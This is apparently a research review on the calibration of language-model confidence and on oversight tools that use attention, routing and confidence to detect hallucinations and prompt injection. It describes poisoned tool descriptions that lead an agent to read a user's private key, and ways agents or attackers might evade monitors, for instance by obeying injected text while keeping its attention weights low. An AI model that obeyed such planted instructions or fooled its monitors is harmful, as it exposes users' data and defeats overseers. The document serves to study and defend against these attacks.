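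The choice of prompt also affects which form of confidence looks better. On average, stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the form with the higher AUROC changed with the prompt by more than sampling error could explain. Kim and Kang note that earlier comparisons had disagreed, and differences in prompts could account for some of that. The original prompt seems the natural choice for a deployed system, because it is the one the model was answering.

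The models also stated their confidence in answers they were given. These ratings barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, changed with how a correct answer was written, and favoured the models' own wrong answers.

### Stated confidence in frontier models

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that people who see only a model's text depend on the confidence it states and on behaviour such as hedging or refusing, even if its token probabilities are better calibrated.

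ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guesses at random and states 25 per cent would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

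A Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy and ranking, so it is easier to interpret beside the score of a constant forecast. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Always stating 82.7 per cent confidence would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, and Gemini's varying confidence lowered that by about 28 per cent. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5 per cent. A constant forecast at that accuracy would score 0.208, so the volunteer's varying confidence roughly halved the error. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence was a considerably better guide to whether an answer was correct than Gemini's was. However, the comparison relies on one person, and the published accuracies for the four equal-sized categories average 66 per cent rather than 70.5.

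More computation before answering improved GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but the score was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, which does not fit the common view that language models always overstate their confidence. On harder questions the picture reverses. Scale AI runs a leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions, and computes calibration error from the models' stated confidence. It uses the root mean square of the gaps, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures of 18 February 2026:

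| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 |

With accuracies this low, errors of this size must come mostly from overconfidence. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of them. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology answers might be wrong, and a model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question is marked as confidently wrong. Even so, the two best performers on ConfidenceBench were poorly calibrated here, so good calibration on one set of questions is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

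### Effects of training

The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant may be one source of overconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which assistants were often more overconfident than their pretrained versions, and in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer, made stated confidence worse. Its own experiments used only finished assistants, so they cannot separate the effects of the training stages. Kim and Kang tested the pretrained versions of their five models, but they studied how the prompt affects the comparison between token and stated confidence. Measured by ECE, changing the prompt clearly altered that comparison in 11 of 20 combinations for the pretrained versions and in 19 for the assistants.

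Further training can also reduce overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that, after calibration training, gave most of its wrong answers with low confidence and reasoned as accurately as before. The paper argues that the pretrained model already contained the necessary signal and that training helped the model put it into words. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found one direction in the hidden state that carried well-calibrated information about accuracy and another, almost at right angles to it, that controlled the stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate lowered the calibration error in every model they tested.

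However, this kind of training may not carry over to new subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how consistently the model would give the same answer. Outside its training data, a model that would give the same wrong answer every time is therefore likely to report high confidence in it.

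### Agents over whole tasks

An agent's success depends on a whole series of actions, and the token probabilities of its output are a weak guide to it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three open coding models on tasks that required up to ten turns of shell commands, database queries or Python. It compared four ways of predicting success. The simplest summarised the token probabilities over the whole run and calibrated the result. Another used the way such observable signals changed during the run. The other two used the models' hidden states. One measured how far these states moved between steps, and the other was a probe that read them at the end of each action and averaged over the run. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three models.

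| Tasks | Token probabilities | Observable changes | Movement of hidden states | Probe on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 0.48–0.63 | 0.58–0.74 | 0.63–0.76 | 0.65–0.81 |
| Database queries | 0.45–0.70 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.62–0.79 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Python | 0.51–0.56 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.71–0.78 |

In all nine combinations of model and task, the best AUROC came from a method that used hidden states. Token probabilities probably have low AUROCs because most tokens in a command are predictable syntax, and an agent can write a well-formed command that does the wrong thing. They often had the lowest ECE, though. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python, their ECE was 0.002 and their AUROC was 0.52. Their Brier score of 0.230 is almost exactly what the agent would get by always stating its success rate of 35.6 per cent as its confidence.

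The probes need labelled runs for training and access to hidden states, so they can't be used with most commercial models. The action probe averages over the whole run, so its score partly reflects error messages the agent had already received. Mammen and colleagues tested whether the hidden states predict success, but did not alter those states to see whether the agent uses that information.

Lin and colleagues show that good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole task. Suppose an agent must get ten steps right to complete a task. At each step it reports 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time, so its step scores are perfectly calibrated. The share of tasks it completes still depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. It completes 35 per cent if the errors are independent, 90 per cent if they all fall in the same runs, and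 none if every run contains exactly one error.

Lin and colleagues also measured confidence at intermediate points in runs of up to 50 steps, using four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the current step number. Pooling all the points hid overconfidence late in the runs. For example, if agents that state a confidence of 0.8 succeed 90 per cent of the time early on and 70 per cent later, the pooled success rate can still be 80 per cent.

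### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kumaran and colleagues tested in four phases whether a model that can decline to answer uses its confidence to decide when to do so. In Phase 1, models answered 1,000 questions with no way to abstain, and the researchers recorded their token and stated confidence. GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly.

Phase 2 added a fifth option for abstaining, with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. The lower its scaled token confidence had been in Phase 1, the more often it abstained. According to a regression that also included question difficulty, it abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77 per cent. This estimate of its implicit threshold is loose, because the paper's coefficients for a regression on confidence alone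 give 56 per cent. Confidence predicted abstention far better than did question difficulty, question wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text.

When GPT-4o could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1 per cent, only 5.4 points higher than before. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers each roughly followed a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.746 would imply about 82 per cent accuracy on the same number of questions selected by a simple cut-off on token confidence. GPT-4o seems to have used the available information poorly when deciding whether to abstain.

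In Phase 3, the researchers computed a steering vector for Gemma 3 27B from the average difference in hidden states between correct answers the model had strongly preferred to abstaining and correct answers it had only slightly preferred. They added or subtracted this vector at the last token of the prompt on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of questions without steering, 66.5 per cent when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent when steered towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent.

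In Phase 4, the models received an instruction to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, such as 60 per cent. A model that was 80 per cent confident and followed the instruction exactly would answer at any threshold below 80 per cent and abstain at 80 or above.

| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 (%) | Implicit threshold in Phase 2 (%) | Instructed threshold at which a confidence of 80% led to abstaining half the time (%) |
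|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 77 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2 | 38 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0 | 74 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 43.8 | 68 | 67 |

All four models responded to both the instruction and their own confidence, but GPT-4o was much more cautious than its instructions required. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80. The result for Gemma therefore comes from whichever of 20 rewordings produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100, so it shows what Gemma can do with a suitable prompt.

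Stated confidence predicted abstention too. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, the regression's pseudo-R², a measure of how well it fits the data, was 0.153 with token confidence, 0.148 with stated confidence and 0.215 with both, in each case alongside the control variables. Each measure therefore contained information that the other lacked. Adding stated confidence also improved the prediction for the other three models, though only by 0.002 for DeepSeek in Phase 4. The models stated their confidence in a separate run, so those statements could not have caused the abstentions. More likely, similar internal states produced both.

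### The mediation claim

Kumaran and colleagues also estimated how much of the steering effect in Phase 3 passed through confidence. Their answer, 67.1 per cent, comes from a mediation analysis, which checks whether an intervention changes an intermediate quantity that in turn predicts the outcome. The intermediate quantity here was

shift = change in the highest probability among options 1 to 4 − change in the probability of option 5

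where option 5 is abstaining. But Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 had a higher probability than the best of the other four. The shift measures movement towards or away from that point, which makes it very nearly the outcome itself.

Without steering, the best real option had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, a margin of 0.12. Suppose steering changes these to 0.32 and 0.35. The shift is −0.05 − 0.10 = −0.15, the margin becomes −0.03, and the model abstains. An intervention that only raised the logit of "5", and was unrelated to confidence, would produce the same kind of shift, and the analysis would count this as an effect of confidence too.

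The steering vector has a similar problem because the researchers built it from the same margin. Abstaining had an average probability of 0.27 in the low-confidence examples and 0.12 in the high-confidence ones, so the vector may contain a direct push towards option 5 along with any representation of confidence.

The percentages are also not shares of a whole. The analysis attributes 67.1 per cent of the effect to confidence and 26.2 per cent to a changed decision rule, yet the remaining direct effect is 39 per cent (0.32 out of 0.82). Kumaran and colleagues explain that such effects don't sum to the total in a logistic regression.

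A cleaner test would build the vector from Phase 1, where no abstain option existed, and measure confidence as the best option's share of the probability given to the four real options. Phase 2 already avoids the circularity because the researchers measured confidence before the model could abstain, but its evidence is observational. Together, the phases make it likely that something close to confidence drives abstention, but they do not support 67.1 per cent as an estimate of how much.

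Confidence is probably not the only influence on abstention. In Gemma, the hidden state just before the answer in Phase 1 predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, even after the researchers accounted for both forms of confidence. They could not identify the extra information, but it was apparently not hidden knowledge of the right answer, because a probe for correctness added almost nothing (AUROC 0.51).

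### How a model produces a stated figure

A model could work out its confidence only when someone asks, or it could form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Another paper by Kumaran and colleagues, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested which happens, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then the instructions for rating the answer. Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so any assessment found at the line break must have formed before the request for a rating.

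Replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other answers reduced the stated confidence to the lowest rating. Then restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone brought back part of the original confidence, with the largest effect around layer 25 of 62. Restoring it at the token after the line break had no effect. Restoring it at the last token of the prompt, where the model writes its rating, brought back nearly all of the confidence, but only from about layer 30 onwards.

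The researchers also swapped hidden states between questions. Replacing a confident answer's line-break state with that of an unconfident answer lowered its confidence rating, even though the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two confident answers did not lower the rating, so the line break carries information about confidence as well as about the answer's content.

With a short prompt, preventing the last token from attending to the line break changed about 21 per cent of ratings, compared with about 10 per cent for a control token. Preventing it from attending directly to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The assessment therefore seems to form at the line break and move to the end of the prompt when the model produces a rating. The effect was modest, which suggests there are other routes. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break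 had no detectable effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the many tokens in between.

The stored assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the hidden state at the line break explained 38 per cent. Changing the hidden state just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence, but the steering in Phase 3 of the abstention study, which also acted before any answer existed, strongly affected abstention. Stated confidence and abstention therefore seem to depend on at least partly different computations.

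Zhao and colleagues studied why models state such high confidence. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and examined wrong answers that a model rated highly. They replaced each wrong answer with the true one and selected the cases in which the model's confidence then fell sharply. They traced the difference to a small group of components in the middle and late layers that pushed the rating upwards. Largely the same components appeared on three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the total, reduced the models' preference for high ratings over low ones by 74 to 79 per cent in these cases.

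These components responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Steering them lowered Qwen's ECE on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111. In Llama, replacing their output with an average lowered ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. The improvement on multiple-choice questions was smaller. Zhao and colleagues did not report AUROC, so part of the gain may come from lowering every rating. There is some sign of this in Llama, where the setting with the best ECE had a Brier score of 0.161, worse than the 0.146 of a gentler setting with an ECE of 0.063.

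The two accounts can both be right. A model may store a moderately informative assessment after its answer, and later components may inflate it before the model states a figure. In Gemma, stated confidence ranked answers fairly well on general-knowledge questions, with an AUROC of 0.71. Miao and Ungar's finding of separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence is also consistent with this explanation. But nobody has yet tested both mechanisms in the same model, and Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the stated figure was badly wrong.

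### Influence, accuracy and reasons

GPT-4o's stated confidence predicted when the model would abstain almost as well as its token confidence did, but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A company could use stated confidence to forecast which questions an assistant will decline, but it would catch few of the assistant's errors. By contrast, Mammen and colleagues' probes predict an agent's success, whether or not the agent uses the information the probes detect.

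Neither use explains why the model gave a particular answer. The shop assistant's confidence of 0.96 in "fourteen days" would look the same whether the answer came from the old forum post, a fact from training or a phrase in the instructions. If low confidence leads the assistant to abstain, the score partly explains why it did not answer, but not why its confidence was low.

### A check on a user's own cases

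Calibration varies so much between sets of questions and prompts that users have to measure it on cases like their own. About 600 recent answers marked right or wrong are enough for a useful check, with 200 used to fit a correction and 400 to test it. The user should draw the answers at random and record each one's stated confidence and, if the provider exposes it, token probability. Kim and Kang recommend checking that both scores and the mark refer to the same answer. The token probability should come from the prompt that produced that answer.

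AUROC is the figure to look at first. With 400 test answers, 80 per cent of them right, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.06. An AUROC close to 0.5 means the score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, so better calibration will not help reviewers choose which answers to check. Comparing the score with a trivial baseline, such as the length of the answer or, for an agent, the number of steps so far, is also useful.

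If the ranking is good, the user can fit a temperature, or a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, on the 200 answers and compute the ECE on the other 400. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of around 0.05 by chance if the 400 answers were spread evenly over ten bins with an accuracy of about 80 per cent in each. Plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence shows whether the score is too high or too low, which the ECE does not show.

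The user should then repeat the comparison for each main type of case, because underconfidence on one type can hide overconfidence on another. Changing the model or rewording the prompt can change any of these figures, so the user should mark a new set of answers after either change.

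## Oversight tools that rely on these quantities

Developers already use attention weights, routing weights and confidence scores to oversee AI systems. Some of their tools only flag a problem, such as an answer that is probably false or an agent that an attacker has hijacked. These tools just have to be accurate on new cases. Other tools identify a cause, such as a document or a tool description, and somebody may then delete the document or ban the company behind the tool. These tools need evidence that the output would have been different without the item they identify.

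### Poisoned tool descriptions

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets outside servers supply the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. An attacker who runs such a server can hide instructions for the agent in this text. For example, the description of a tool for creating folders might tell the agent to read the user's private encryption key first. The agent then reads the key with a legitimate file-reading tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so it doesn't appear in a log of calls.

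Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, look for such attacks in the attention weights. Their tool, MindGuard, discards attention sinks and adds up the squared weights from the tool call to each part of the prompt. Squaring stops a mass of tiny weights from looking important: a hundred weights of 0.01 sum to 1, but their squares sum to only 0.01. For each tool the agent did not call, MindGuard then computes

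ratio = attention to the uncalled tool / (attention to the user's request + attention to the called tool)

If the three sums are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, the ratio is 1.0. When the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard raises an alarm and identifies the uncalled tool as the source. It checks the called tool's name and arguments separately, because some attacks change only an argument, such as the recipient of an email.

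In seven configurations of open models, MindGuard separated attacks from calls made with clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.97 or more. When the harmless calls came from prompts that also contained a poisoned description, which the model had ignored, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99. The choice of threshold matters a great deal, as the results for Qwen3-8B show:

| Alarm threshold | Attacks caught (%) | False alarms, clean prompts (%) | False alarms, poisoned text present but ignored (%) |
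|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 7.5 | 38.9 |
| 0.5 | 97.1 | 1.5 | 13.1 |
| 0.7 | 94.1 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 91.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The 0.0 comes from 479 calls, so the true rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent. Attacks are also much rarer in practice than in this test, which had 68. If one call in 10,000 is an attack, a threshold of 0.7 produces about 40 false alarms for each attack.

Wang and colleagues say that they use attention "without requiring perfect causal interpretability". That position is sound for the alarm, because the alarm's value depends on its error rates, which the 2019 dispute over attention as an explanation doesn't affect. But they also say that the method traces the "causal origin" of an email address, and they offer a formal guarantee that limits the influence of forbidden sources. The guarantee only limits attention, because they use attention to measure influence.

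MindGuard identified the right tool in 95.5 to 100 per cent of the attacks it detected. This is better evidence than the attention weights alone, because the benchmark records which tool description contained the attack, and the agent had made the call the attacker wanted. Nobody has that record in real use, but an operator can get similar evidence by deleting the identified tool's description and repeating the request.

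### Locating injected text

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) searches a long prompt for the passages behind an output that someone has already found to be bad. Averaging attention over all the tokens in a passage has two weaknesses. Most tokens add only noise, and passages that push towards the same output split the attention between them. If m tokens have identical key vectors, softmax gives them equal weights, so none can exceed 1/m. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five most-attended tokens in each passage. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each with 40 per cent of the passages, so that similar passages split attention less often.

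In one test, the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction five times into prompts of about 11,000 words, which they divided into passages of 100 words. In another, they planted five false documents for each question. Every method had to select five passages.

| Method | Named passages that were malicious, injected instructions (%) | Named passages that were malicious, false documents (%) | Seconds per answer, injected instructions |
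|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17 | 27 | 192 |
| Shapley values | 68 | 75 | 456 |
| Average attention | 77 | 75 | 2 |
| AT2 | 87 | 66 | 3 |
| AttnTrace | 99 | 95 | 22 |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because the model could still produce the same output from the remaining copies, as it could with the shop's two pages about returns.

Causal evidence also supports AttnTrace. With three malicious instructions in the prompt, the attack succeeded 77 per cent of the time. After the researchers deleted the five passages that AttnTrace selected, it succeeded 1 per cent of the time. Deleting five passages at random would rarely have this effect, since a prompt had more than a hundred and all the malicious instructions would have to be among the five. The test shows that the selected passages mattered as a group, but not that each one did, because AttnTrace always selected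 five and about 31 per cent of them were not malicious.

*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnLocate, a tool meant to find the exact words that led to a tool call. Gao, Zhang and colleagues state that attention "does not directly indicate behavioral influence", so AttnLocate uses a network trained to recognise the attention pattern that such words leave. A separate rule then checks whether the source of the words had the authority to direct the agent. On average, AttnLocate caught 93.4 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 6.7 per cent of harmless calls. The overlap between the words it marked and the true words averaged 0.74, measured as the length of text covered by both divided by the length covered by either.

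Gao and colleagues also retested MindGuard, which caught only 75 to 81 per cent of attacks, with 9 to 15 per cent false alarms. MindGuard's own paper reports that, for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on and a threshold of 0.5, it caught 95.1 per cent with 7.1 per cent false alarms, about as good as AttnLocate's 92.7 and 5.6 per cent. Different thresholds or test samples might explain the discrepancy. But the results differed even though the two papers share three authors and a benchmark, so a buyer should expect published error rates to change when someone else runs the tool.

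*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention only to pick three passages of about 210 tokens each. A second language model then decides from written rules whether they contain an injected instruction. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, this cut the success rate of attacks from 22 per cent to 1 per cent or less, while the agents' success on legitimate tasks fell from 73 to 71 per cent.

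On AgentDojo, the second model stopped the attacks just as well when it read the whole context, so the attention step added nothing to security. On six collections of longer texts, simple injected instructions succeeded less often with the attention step on four and equally often on two. The largest difference was on computer code, where they succeeded 3 per cent of the time with the step and 10 per cent without it. The step doesn't depend on attention being a cause of the output, because the selected passages only have to include the injected text for the second model to find it.

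### Detecting hallucinations from routing

InnerExpert, the hallucination detector by Fonseca and colleagues, measures how evenly the router spreads its probability, which experts have run so far, and how much their outputs agree. It combines these with standard measures of attention and hidden states. They trained it on news questions from 2024 and 2025, using another language model to label the false parts of the answers. Because InnerExpert predicts whether an answer is correct, using it doesn't require treating these measures as causes of the answer.

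The best versions reached an AUROC of 0.91 per answer and 0.76 per token. Much of that performance seems to be available without routing:

| Signals | OLMoE, per answer | OLMoE, per token | Gemma 4, per answer | Gemma 4, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal from routing or experts | 0.693 | 0.675 | 0.884 | 0.626 |
| Best single standard signal | 0.817 | 0.639 | 0.799 | 0.551 |
| HaluNet, a trained detector without routing signals | 0.851 | – | 0.901 | – |
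| InnerExpert, best version | 0.882 | 0.762 | 0.912 | 0.753 |

InnerExpert leads HaluNet by only 0.03 for OLMoE and 0.01 for Gemma. This lead may not come from routing, because the two detectors also use different classifiers. Training the same classifier with and without the routing signals would measure their contribution.

The standard signals are also stronger than they appear in the table. One attention measure had a token-level AUROC of only 0.30 on OLMoE and 0.31 on Gemma, but reversing its scores would give 0.70 and 0.69, better than any single routing signal. The measure is a running sum of logarithms of attention weights, which are almost always negative, so it falls as the answer gets longer. It may mainly reflect a token's position in the answer, which is known without extra computation. InnerExpert, by contrast, roughly triples the time needed to generate an answer.

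On Gemma, the router was usually more undecided when the answer was right (its indecision had an AUROC of 0.33 for false answers). Someone who intuitively took an undecided router as a sign of an unsure model could therefore also be misled.

There is even less support for using routing to recognise dangerous requests. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared the routing of ten harmful and ten harmless prompts in Mixtral 8x7B, which has 256 experts across its layers. In the group averages, 174 experts covered 80 per cent of the routing for harmful prompts, and 176 did so for harmless ones. The difference was reversed for individual prompts, which needed an average of 154 experts if harmful and 151 if harmless. Most experts served both groups about equally, and Siddiky calls the separation modest. With only ten prompts in each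 group, an expert that seems to be used more for harmful requests may just be responding to their wording.

### Thresholds for human review

A confidence threshold sends doubtful cases to people. It concludes only that a case is worth checking, so it needs no causal reading, but it does need a score that ranks wrong answers below right ones. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and staff have time to check the 200 with the lowest confidence. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the results are roughly:

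| AUROC of the confidence score | Errors among the 200 checked answers | Errors left among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 122 |
| 0.9 | 133 | 67 |

An AUROC of 0.7 may sound respectable, but here more than half the errors still reach customers.

When there is no fixed number of checks, costs can set the threshold. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a check

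assuming the checker always finds the error. If a check costs £2 and an error £20, staff should see every case with a confidence below 0.9. This rule depends on calibration as well as ranking, because it treats 0.9 as a real probability.

Companies also use language models to check other models' work, and can use a confidence threshold to select which of the reviewer's verdicts a person sees. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. Some recommendations met all the criteria and others violated exactly one. Each reviewer gave a verdict and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

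Qwen3-Next 80B's reported confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so a threshold would treat the two kinds of verdict almost alike. It also made the most wrong rejections, turning down 98 per cent of the good recommendations in one condition. For other models, average confidence was lower in wrong rejections than in right acceptances, by 6.6 points for MiniMax M2.5, 13.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.7 for Gemma 3 27B, so a threshold could catch some of their wrong rejections.

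The cases in these comparisons differ in verdict as well as in correctness. A reviewer might report less confidence whenever it rejects something, even when it is right to do so. A company that wants people to recheck rejections should therefore compare the reviewer's confidence in wrong rejections with its confidence in right ones.

### How a tool stops working

A new model version can change what a number means, and a change of settings can have as large an effect. In their main tests, Gao and colleagues trained a separate AttnLocate detector for each combination of model and benchmark. When they applied a detector trained on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on to other configurations, its AUROC fell from 0.988 to between 0.859 and 0.921. It scored 0.867 on the same model with reasoning switched off, compared with 0.949 for a detector trained on that setting.

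AttnLocate's error rates changed with the length of the context. It missed 3 per cent of attacks in contexts of up to 256 tokens and 14 per cent in contexts of more than 2,048. Its false alarms fell from 7.1 to 1.6 per cent over the same range, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have thought the tool was improving.

Inputs can also shift when another part of the system changes. Chen and colleagues kept the recommendations and evidence the same but added an account of the steps the recommending model had supposedly taken. The five reviewers wrongly rejected an average of 39 per cent of the good recommendations without an account and 60 per cent with a detailed one. They caught almost all the bad recommendations in both cases. An update that only makes a model describe its work at greater length could therefore send many more good recommendations back for rework.

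The third danger is training that rewards a good-looking score. If a developer penalises an agent whenever MindGuard raises an alarm, the agent might learn to ignore poisoned descriptions, or it might learn to obey them while giving them lower attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models suggest that the second outcome is possible, although those were small classifiers. Stated confidence is even easier to alter, since a model can learn to write "60%" instead of "95%" without improving its answers.

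Attackers also have an incentive to evade these tools. Wang and colleagues argue that an attack could evade MindGuard only by controlling the agent while keeping attention to the poisoned text negligible in every layer. This seems difficult, but they call their argument "a heuristic, not a formal proof".

### Who can read the numbers

Most of these tools need access that outsiders lack when the language model is closed. In late 2026 the position is broadly this:

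| Quantity | Who can read it for a closed model |
|---|---|
| Attention weights and routing weights | The model's provider |
| Relevance scores | Whoever runs the retriever, often the company deploying the system |
| Tool-selection probabilities | The provider, and customers whose interface returns token probabilities |
| Token-probability confidence | The same |
| Stated confidence | Anyone who can send the model a prompt |

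Since most deployed models don't expose token probabilities, outsiders usually have to repeat a request many times and count the results.

MindGuard is meant mainly for providers to run on their own models. Gao and colleagues mention Claude Fable 5 as an example of such a service, since Anthropic runs safeguards that read the model's internal activations. When a provider runs the tool, an outside overseer sees at most the alarms and has to rely on the provider for the error rates.

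AttnTrace and AgentWatcher get around the restriction by using the attention weights of a small open model in place of the closed one's. To trace GPT-5's outputs, AttnTrace gave the prompt and output to Llama-3.1-8B and used that model's attention weights. Deleting the passages it identified cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 from 60 per cent to zero. Because those attention weights were never part of GPT-5's computation, the only evidence that the passages influenced GPT-5 comes from deleting them.

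### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and describe the measures for human oversight, including technical aids for interpreting its output. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

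Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The article mentions available interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe any.

Neither article requires an attention map or a causal account of every output. A confidence score with measured error rates could help people interpret a system correctly. But a routing weight presented as the reason for a decision could mislead them if nobody had tested whether larger weights meant more influence on the output.

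An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### An acceptance procedure

An organisation that is considering one of these tools can test it on its own system before relying on it:

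1. Write down what the tool will be used to claim: that something is wrong, that an answer is probably false, or that a particular item caused the output. Decide in advance which error rates would be acceptable.
2. Check that the tool reads the model that will be in use, with the same version and settings. If it reads a stand-in, treat its output as a lead to investigate.
3. Run it on at least 300 harmless cases from ordinary work. If none raises an alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably below 1 per cent. Include harmless cases that resemble attacks, such as a prompt with a poisoned description that the model ignored.
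4. Run it on about 200 known failures or staged attacks, including long inputs and attacks by someone who knows how the tool works. If it catches 90 per cent, the margin of error is about four points.
5. Compare it with something simpler. For a hallucination detector this could be the length of the answer, and for an attention tool it could be a second model that reads the whole prompt.
6. If the tool names culprits, delete the named item and any copies of it, run the system again, and compare the effect with that of deleting random text of the same length.
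7. Convert the error rates into alarms per day, using a realistic estimate of how rare real failures are. Check that staff can handle that number.
8. After launch, have people check a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm, because the tool's own reports cannot reveal what it misses. Repeat steps 3 to 6 after any change to the model, its settings, the prompt or the kind of input.
9. Keep the tool's score out of the model's training. If the developer has already trained against it, repeat the tests with new cases and judge the model by what it did, without using the score.
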